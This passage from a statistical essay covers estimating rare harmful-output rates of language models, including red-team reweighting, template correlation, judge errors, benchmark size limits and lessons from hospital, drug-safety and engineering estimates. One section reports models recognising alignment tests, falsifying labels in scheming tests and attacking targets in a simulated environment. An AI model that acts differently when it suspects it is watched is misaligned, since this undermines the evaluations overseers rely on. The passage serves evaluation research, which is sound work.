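The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Smoothing did not cause this error, since the Jeffreys formula changes a rare rate by at most about half a case in a sample of 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect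 environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

They also compared their forecasts with the previous model's real rate, which an evaluator might use as a prior mean. The simulation did better than the old rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. An earlier model's rate therefore seems to be a good prior mean when little has changed, but an evaluator cannot know in advance whether that is the case.

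Real rates also change after a model is released, so an estimate that is accurate for one week's traffic can be wrong for the next. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, perhaps because OpenAI changed system prompts and users changed what they asked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of this type, such as about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not check its GPT-5.5 predictions, however, because it had changed the simulation so much that they were no longer comparable with the later measurements.

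### From the red-team set to users' prompts

Williams and colleagues could sample ordinary conversations. The raw proportion of harmful outputs in a red-team set is unbiased only for that set, and it can be wrong by orders of magnitude as an estimate of the rate for users' prompts.

If the evaluator can sort prompts into types, and knows what fraction w of real traffic belongs to each type, the rate in use is

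w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the harmful-output rate for that type. Replacing each p with the plain share for its type gives an unbiased estimate.

Suppose a red-team set has 500 direct harmful requests, of which 5 draw harmful answers, and 500 jailbreaks, of which 45 do. The overall share is 50/1,000, or 5%. In real traffic, suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a direct harmful request and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak. Their contribution to the rate in use is

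0.001 × 1% + 0.0001 × 9% = 0.0019%

The other 99.89% of prompts are ordinary, and the red-team set contains none of them. If ordinary prompts produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, the overall rate in use is about 0.003%, and the red-team figure of 5% is about 1,700 times too high. If they produce one once in 10,000 times, the overall rate is 0.012%, and most of the harm comes from ordinary prompts, which nobody tested. By comparison, shrinkage in the twenty-category example changed the worst estimate from 5% to 3%.

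Reweighting therefore works only for kinds of prompts that appear in the test. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking the two sets of prompts, a clean result on one places no upper bound on the rate for the other. Kaur also compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

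Outside evaluators can partly substitute public chat records for private traffic. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The increase is surprisingly small, although the WildChat users, like those in the private traffic, were talking to OpenAI models.

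Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for this with weights, as in importance sampling.

### A hundred prompts from ten templates

When a red team rewords a few templates, the plain share stays unbiased if the templates are a fair sample, but its extra variance depends on how strongly the answers are correlated. Suppose each template produces m prompts and the labels of any two answers from one template have correlation ρ. The number of harmful answers from that template has variance

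m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. For 100 prompts split evenly among 10 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the prompts carry about as much information as 100/5.5 = 18 independent ones. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 independent prompts.

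Related prompts also make it more likely that an evaluation finds no harmful outputs. In the extreme case, where a template either always elicits harmful output or never does, a model with a 5% failure rate passes all ten templates 60% of the time, but would pass 100 independent prompts only 0.6% of the time.

This strengthens the case for shrinkage in one respect. For a category with a true rate of 5%, shrinking toward 1% with a strength of 100 gave a mean squared error 9% larger than the plain share's. With a design effect of 5.5, the same shrinkage gives a mean squared error 60% smaller than the plain share's, because there is much more noise to remove.

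However, the same correlation can mislead an evaluator who fits the prior to the data. In the twenty-category example, the counts varied 1.91 times as much as binomial chance would predict, and the fit attributed the excess to differences in the true rates. If each category's 100 prompts had come from 10 templates, a correlation of 0.1 within templates would have produced the same excess with every true rate at 1%. The best estimate for the worst category would then be 1% instead of 3%. The evaluator needs the results for each template, not just the category totals, to distinguish between these explanations.

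Kaur recommends that evaluators report the correlation or an upper limit on it, but found no frontier disclosure that did. Kaur also warns against putting the reduced sample size into an exact binomial formula, because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model that treats each template as a group is a sounder way to calculate the interval.

### Models that recognise a test

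A model may behave differently when it appears to be under test, and current models can usually tell when they are. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's behaviour and asked whether each record came from a test or real use. The copies classified 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

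Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained explicit suspicion of an alignment test in 27% of runs on one set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI reports Apollo's figures for GPT-6 Astra as 41% at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum.

If a model suspects a test in a fraction a of runs, misbehaves at rate q in those runs and at rate p otherwise, the expected share of harmful outputs is

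(1 − a)p + a·q

If Astra suspected a test in 41% of Apollo's label-falsification runs and never falsified labels in those, its observed rate of 0.17% would correspond to 0.29% in the other runs. That correction is modest, but it covers only suspicion that the model wrote down. If the model had recognised every run as a test without writing that down, the observed rate would provide no information about p. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment.

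When OpenAI excluded simulated coding runs in which the model expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that expressed suspicion does not explain the difference between them.

Test awareness can also make a model look more harmful than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked outside targets only because it had worked out that they were fake, the 12% rate overstates how often it would attack real ones. The Institute had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results. Choosing between x/n and a shrunken estimate cannot resolve this uncertainty, which is about which rate the test measured.

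### The judge's mistakes

Some judging errors are deliberate. Anthropic says it grades harmful requests conservatively to reveal more kinds of failure. It flagged many answers that discouraged illegal drug use but included procedural detail. Fable 5.1's 5.3% failure rate without a system prompt includes such answers, so an evaluator with a narrower definition of harm would report a lower rate.

Unintended errors matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The share of answers it flags is on average

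0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%

The expected estimate, 1.09%, is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are wrong. Testing more answers would bring the estimate closer to 1.09% rather than to the true rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect screening tests, reverses this calculation:

corrected rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

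Here the denominator is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. The corrected estimate is unbiased if both of the judge's error rates are known exactly. With 1,000 answers, the judge flags 10.9 on average, and the correction subtracts 10 for expected false alarms. But the estimated harmful-output rate is negative whenever the judge flags nine or fewer, which happens about 35% of the time.

Most people would report zero when the estimate is negative. This reduces the mean squared error by about 40%, but it also introduces bias, because negative estimates no longer offset the high ones. The average reported rate becomes 0.2%, twice the true rate.

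The correction also requires an extremely accurate estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 1.1% of harmless answers but the evaluator believes it flags 1%, the corrected estimate averages 0.21%, more than double what it would be with the right false-alarm rate. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless answers.

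Another approach, prediction-powered inference, does not need the judge's error rates in advance. People label a random subset of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) to the share of all answers that the judge labels harmful. This estimate is unbiased if the human labels are right. With 1,000 human labels and unlimited judge labels, though, the simplest form of the method has a typical error of about 0.32 percentage points here, compared with 0.1 for the human labels alone. The judge makes about ten mistakes for every real harm, so using its labels adds more noise than it removes. The method works much better when harms are more common than judging errors.

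Checking the flagged answers by hand reduces the typical error to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Only about 11 of 1,000 answers are flagged, and after a person removes the false flags, the evaluator can divide the remaining share by 0.9 to allow for missed harms. The exact detection rate matters little. If the judge caught 80% of harmful answers instead of 90%, the average estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.09%.

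Outside synthetic tests built to check OpenAI's misalignment monitor, every flag it has raised at the highest severity level has been a false positive. OpenAI also cautions that the labels behind its GPT-5.6 forecasts may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours. Even if there were no violations, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a rate of 10 per 100,000, more than the 8.6 in the harassment forecast.

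Comparing forecasts with real use would not expose this kind of error. Williams and colleagues applied the same judge before and after release, so its mistakes affect both figures. A forecast can closely match the later measurement even if most of the flags in both are false.

### How much a clean benchmark can establish

Suppose an evaluator had independent prompts, a perfect judge and a model that could not recognise a test. The number of prompts would still limit what a clean result could show. Kaur's comparison of two possible rates, described earlier, gives this limit. For a worrying rate p and a lower rate r·p, a clean sample of n answers multiplies the odds on the worrying rate by

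[(1 − p)/(1 − r·p)]^n

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their previous value, the evaluator needs approximately

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

When the safe rate is half the worrying one, reducing the odds that a model has the worrying rate by a factor of ten takes 458 clean answers if that rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 prompts, no benchmark can even halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that more prompts would be the wrong remedy for a harm that rare, but does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare.

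The required reduction in the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Someone who considers the release 100 times as bad as the delay, and starts from even odds, should release only if the odds fall to 1 in 100. That takes 915 answers with no harmful output if the worrying rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur applied this reasoning to eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite, so it tests their size, not their quality. Two of the suites do not measure harmful answers directly. XSTest mainly covers excessive refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

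Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, which is enough for a result with no harmful answers to support an upper limit of 1% on the harm rate. A model with a 1% rate would get through 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer less than 5% of the time. None of the suites is large enough to support a limit of 0.1%. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

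Comparing two models is even harder. If the harmful-output rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the change ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer can therefore have good evidence that its new model's rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is lower than the previous model's.

A test with no harmful answers can be stronger or weaker evidence than a test with one, depending on the rates being compared. With 520 prompts, rates of 1% and 0.5% predict 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers, so a result of only one favours the lower rate and should not be treated as bad news. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, which is stronger evidence than a result of none would be.

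The bound applies to independent answers that turn harmful at the model's own rate, so it does not cover importance sampling. Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive red teaming, where testers change their approach based on the model's answers. A whole campaign then counts as one trial, because attempts that build on one another are not independent.

If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. About 4,400 prompts with no harmful output would reduce the odds equally if dangerous models had a harmful-output rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. These numbers are illustrative. To get real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign on a model known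 to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur says that developers often have models known to be dangerous but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them.

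## The record of shrunken estimates in medicine and engineering

Language model developers mostly publish plain proportions, so there is little record of how shrunken estimates of harmful-output rates perform in practice. Health agencies and engineers have used shrunken estimates of other rare harms for decades. In some cases, researchers later gathered enough data to see which estimates were wrong and why.

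### Small hospitals that looked average

Medicare, the US public insurer that mainly covers people over 65, published death rates for each hospital on its Hospital Compare website. For heart attacks, the rate was the share of patients who died within 30 days, about 15% nationally. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) analysed two and a half years of Medicare records. The median hospital in those records had 79 heart attack patients, and some had only one.

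Hospital Compare steadied the small hospitals' rates with a regression. A patient's risk of death depended on age, earlier illnesses and an effect for the hospital. The model assumed that the hospital effects followed a single bell curve, with the same centre for hospitals of every size. The published rate was

national rate × (deaths predicted at this hospital) / (deaths predicted for the same patients at a typical hospital)

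A hospital with few patients got an effect near the centre of the curve, so its published rate was close to the national one. For illustration, under the beta-binomial formula with a prior mean of 15% and a strength of 200 patients, a hospital where 3 of 10 patients died would get a rate of 15.7%, while one where 300 of 1,000 died would get 27.5%.

This works well if small hospitals are about as good as large ones on average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested that assumption with claims for 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The average death rate that the model assigned to small hospitals was significantly lower than their actual rate, and the model's predictions improved when they added each hospital's number of heart attack patients.

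Small hospitals together had enough patients to reveal the error, though no single one did. George and colleagues call it "a mistake" to assign small hospitals an average risk. They let the centre of the bell curve depend on a hospital's number of patients. In the simplest version of their model, the odds of death at a hospital with 10 heart attack patients in three years are about 60% higher than at one with 1,000, for patients with the same recorded risks. Ross, Normand, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, found lower death rates at busier hospitals for heart failure and pneumonia too.

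The understatement can be large. Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, 2020) applied Medicare's method to 115,084 heart valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. They chose this operation because its death rate depends strongly on how often a hospital performs it. In the table, a ratio of 1 means there were as many deaths as expected from the patients' condition.

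| Operations at the hospital | Actual ratio for the group | Median shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The smallest hospitals had 90% more deaths than expected, yet the typical one looked almost exactly average.

### The defence, and a better target

Medicare asked a committee of statisticians to assess its method. In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) defend shrinkage with the example of a hospital that admits two heart attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but almost all hospitals have true rates between 5% and 25%. Reporting the observed rate would therefore almost certainly mislead patients.

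The committee's main suggestion was to keep shrinking each hospital's rate, but toward the average of similar hospitals. Glance and colleagues tried this, using the number of operations to define similar hospitals. The median shrunken ratio then no longer differed significantly from the actual ratio in any size group.

The new target also changed the ratings of the smallest hospitals. Of the 93 that had three stars out of five under the old method, 13 fell to one star and 43 to two. Medicare does not publish ratings for hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, and above that cutoff the two methods gave different stars only about 10% of the time. Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method does not distort the published ratings. That conclusion is fair for the stars, but hospitals with 25 to 49 operations still had an actual ratio of 1.37 and a typical estimate of 0.98, and a five-star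 scale is too coarse to show most of that error.

Ash and colleagues were wary of basing the shrinkage target on patient numbers. An excellent small hospital would look worse because other small hospitals are bad. Small hospitals might also treat sicker patients in ways the records miss, or have few patients because their past results drove people away. The committee preferred to try other characteristics first, such as the number of beds, and thought patient numbers from earlier years were probably safe to use.

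The committee also objected to how Congress used a related figure. The law penalised any hospital with more readmissions than expected, so 11 readmissions against 10 expected counted the same as 110 against 100. Ash and colleagues recommended basing the penalty on the probability that a hospital's true ratio of actual to expected readmissions exceeds 1. With the Jeffreys prior, that probability is about 64% in the first case and 84% in the second.

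### Side effects with a single report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from companies, doctors and patients. Its staff want to know which side effects people report unusually often with a particular drug. DuMouchel (1999), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables*, explains that this is difficult because the table of drugs and side effects has millions of cells, and most hold a count of 0 or 1.

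For each pair of drug and side effect, an analyst can calculate an expected count E from how often each appears in the whole database, then divide the actual count N by E. This ratio is unstable when E is tiny. If a million unrelated pairs each had an expected count of 0.01, about 10,000 of them would get at least one report by chance, and each of those would have a ratio of 100 or more.

DuMouchel's method assumes that N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the pair's true ratio, and that the values of λ across the table follow a mixture of two gamma distributions. A gamma distribution covers all positive numbers and has parameters α and β. With just one of them as the prior, the shrunken ratio is

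(α + N) / (β + E)

The calculation adds α imaginary reports to the real ones and β to the expected ones, just as it does for harmful-output rates. The analyst fits the parameters to the whole table. Using two gamma distributions lets the method shrink ordinary pairs heavily and extreme ones less.

A simple example uses one gamma distribution with α = β = 1. A pair with one report and 0.01 expected has a plain ratio of 100 and a shrunken ratio of 2. A pair with 20 reports and 0.2 expected has the same plain ratio but a shrunken ratio of 17.5. Drug-safety analysts often flag a pair only when there is a 95% probability that its true ratio is at least 2. The second pair easily meets this threshold, while the first would need five reports to meet it.

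That wait comes from avoiding false alarms. Hauben and Reich (2004), in *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes*, measured it on 136 pairs of a drug and a side effect newly added to its label in the second half of 2001. They compared the shrunken method with a simple rule, which flags a pair when the side effect's share of the drug's reports is more than twice its share of other drugs' reports and the difference passes a basic significance test.

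The simple rule flagged 77 of the 136 pairs. The shrunken method flagged 40, all of which the simple rule also flagged. The simple rule flagged 32 of those 40 earlier, usually by two to five years, and the other eight in the same year. Some of the late or missed side effects were medically serious.

The comparison puts shrinkage at a disadvantage. Every pair in the sample had ended up on a label, so the study could count missed signals but not false alarms, and a rule that flagged every report immediately would have beaten both methods. Of the 69 pairs that the simple rule caught alone or first, it flagged 24 after only one or two reports, when coincidences are most common. The shrunken method also adjusted for age, sex and year and used a cautious lower limit, so shrinkage was not the only cause of the delay. Hauben and Reich, who both worked at the drug company Pfizer, do not recommend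 either method over the other.

Both methods missed 59 pairs, some involving liver failure and severe allergic reactions. Analysts now often use the two kinds of method together, as *Indication-specific adverse event profiles of semaglutide and liraglutide* (2026) does for two diabetes and weight-loss drugs. *Safety of tildrakizumab* (2024) gives the usual reason that simple ratios detect problems earlier, while Bayesian methods raise fewer false alarms.

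### Railways and reactors with no failures

Engineers often have to estimate the rate of an accident that has not happened yet. Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007), in *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, studied train derailments in the UK, where the estimates help decide which precautions are worth their cost. For a hazard that has never caused a derailment, the plain estimate is zero. They call this overly optimistic, but say default priors can be overly conservative, and propose pooling data across hazards instead.

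A cautious default can overstate the total risk when an engineer adds up many hazards. Suppose 100 hazards together caused eight derailments in ten years, or 0.8 a year. The Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate adds half an imaginary derailment to each hazard, so the estimates add up to 58 derailments in ten years, or 5.8 a year. Pulling each hazard's estimate toward the group average keeps the total at 0.8 a year and still gives every hazard a rate above zero. Quigley and colleagues call pooling "unbiased", although in the sense defined earlier it is at best calibrated across the hazards in the pool.

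Xiao and Xie (2016), in *A Shrinkage Approach for Failure Rate Estimation of Rare Events*, pool data from different systems, some of which have failed, and report smaller errors than other methods in most of their simulations. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe another option for a system that has never failed. They break it into parts that have failed, then calculate the system's failure rate from the parts' rates.

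Nuclear engineers often know the industry's average failure rate for a component but have few tests of the particular one they are assessing. A common choice is the "constrained noninformative" prior, which keeps the industry average as its mean and is otherwise meant to be as vague as possible. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, show that it can be far from vague. In their example, a pump has an average failure rate of 0.1%, and the prior is equivalent to about half a failure in about 500 imaginary starts. The table applies this prior to 50 real attempts to start the pump.

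| Failures in 50 starts | Plain share | Jeffreys prior | Constrained prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 4.6% |

The shrunken estimate for a pump that fails half the time is below 5%. An evaluator would similarly underestimate a high harmful-output rate by using a prior centred on 0.1% with the weight of half a harmful answer.

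Kelly and colleagues compare remedies that keep roughly the same typical failure rate but allow for much higher ones. A mixture prior with a 1% chance that the pump is degraded gives an estimate of 5.75% after 10 failures, still far below the observed 20%, because it assumes that degraded pumps fail only 1% of the time on average. With a very heavy-tailed prior, the estimate stays near the industry average after no failures or one, and follows the data after two or more. The prior's tail therefore has to reach the failure rates that would matter most, even if the engineer thinks them very unlikely.

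### Assuming the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as a reactor's shutdown system, sometimes avoid choosing a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some limit. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

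Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out that answer for whether software will handle its next m requests without failing. An evaluator might apply the method to a language model. For example, the evaluator is 90% sure that the harmful-output rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and has no firm view about the other 10%. After the model gives 1,000 harmless answers, the evaluator wants the probability that the next 1,000 will also be harmless.

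The most pessimistic choice is to put the other 10% on a rate of about 0.07%. That rate is low enough that a model has a 48% chance of passing the test, but high enough that it has a 52% chance of failing over the next 1,000 answers. This choice lowers the probability that the next 1,000 answers are all harmless to 96.4%. Putting the 10% on a rate of 100% would leave the probability at 99%, because a model with that rate could not have given 1,000 harmless answers and the evaluator could rule it out.

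A single harmful answer would reduce the guaranteed probability of 1,000 harmless answers to zero, however many harmless answers the evaluator had already seen. This is because the worst prior would put the 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which the harmful answer rules out, and the other 10% on rates close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad reply that this result is only as conservative as the stated beliefs allow. To avoid it, the evaluator has to divide the possible rates into at least three ranges and justify a probability for each.

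The next table shows how many test requests the method requires for a 99% probability that the 46 requests after them succeed. The worst priors give each of three ranges the same probability as the uniform prior does. One boundary between the ranges is 1 in a million, and the table shows the other.

| Failures in the test | Uniform prior | Worst prior, boundary at 1 in 10,000 | Worst prior, boundary at 1 in 100,000 |
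|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |

With no failures, the worst priors require about ten times as many requests as the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, a few thousand successes rule out nearly all possible rates. In the 46,861 case, the worst prior puts almost all of the same probability on a single rate of about 1 in 4,200, which takes much longer to rule out. If the boundary were above roughly 1 in 4,600, no amount of further testing could support the claim after one failure.

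The worst-case prior depends on the claim, so an engineer can't reuse one cautious prior for every claim. The method also assumes failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably.

They also describe a rule from Littlewood and Wright (1997) for software that fails a test and is then fixed. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the test from zero. An evaluator who retests a language model after patching a jailbreak faces the same choice.

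### What carries over to language models

The check that revealed the problem with Hospital Compare's estimates, comparing a group's average shrunken estimate with its observed rate, also works for red-team results. If a test includes 40 categories with 25 prompts each, and 30 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the group's observed rate is 3%. With a prior mean of 1% and a prior strength of 100 prompts, the shrunken estimates average 1.4%. Each category has too few answers to show the error, but the group's rate has a standard error of only about half a percentage point. Shrinking toward the group's 3% rate instead removes the gap.

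Evaluators have some reason to expect this problem, because they may write the fewest prompts for harms that are new to them, and developers may have trained the model least on those harms. A small sample would then be a warning sign, as it was for hospitals. The twenty-category example could not show this because every category had 100 prompts.

Experience in drug safety suggests separating the estimate of a rate from the decision to investigate. A single harmful answer in a new category can be reason enough to read the transcript and write more prompts, even if the best estimate of the rate barely changes. Following up a false alarm is much quicker in AI evaluation than in medicine, because an evaluator can collect another thousand answers in an afternoon, while a drug regulator has to wait for more patients to fall ill.

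The committee's advice on penalties would also suit a release rule, but the decision would still depend on the prior. For example, a rule might block release if the true rate of harmful answers in any category is probably above 5%. For the worst of the twenty categories, with 5 harmful answers in 100, the probability that the true rate is above 5% is 6% under the fitted prior and 61% under a uniform prior, so this category would block release only under the uniform prior.

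AI evaluations often lack other conditions that made these methods workable. Medicare had thousands of hospitals treating the same illness, and most of them stayed open from year to year. An evaluator has a few dozen categories, whose boundaries are partly subjective. Splitting "cyberattacks" into five categories would change the fitted prior even if the model stayed the same. A new model may also replace the tested one within months.

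Outcomes are also harder to observe in model evaluation. Medicare records show which patients died, but a red team has a judge's opinion of an answer, and usually nobody learns whether a harmful answer given to a real user led to any harm. In this respect model evaluation is closer to drug safety, where people fail to report many side effects and blame the wrong drug for others.

Long follow-up is possible in principle, because a popular model can produce more answers in a day than Medicare has heart attack patients in a year. OpenAI has checked forecasts against real traffic. But outside evaluators rarely have traffic records, and attackers change their behaviour, which has no parallel in heart attack care. If a shrunken estimate leads a developer to neglect one weak category, attackers who discover the weakness will send more requests of that kind.
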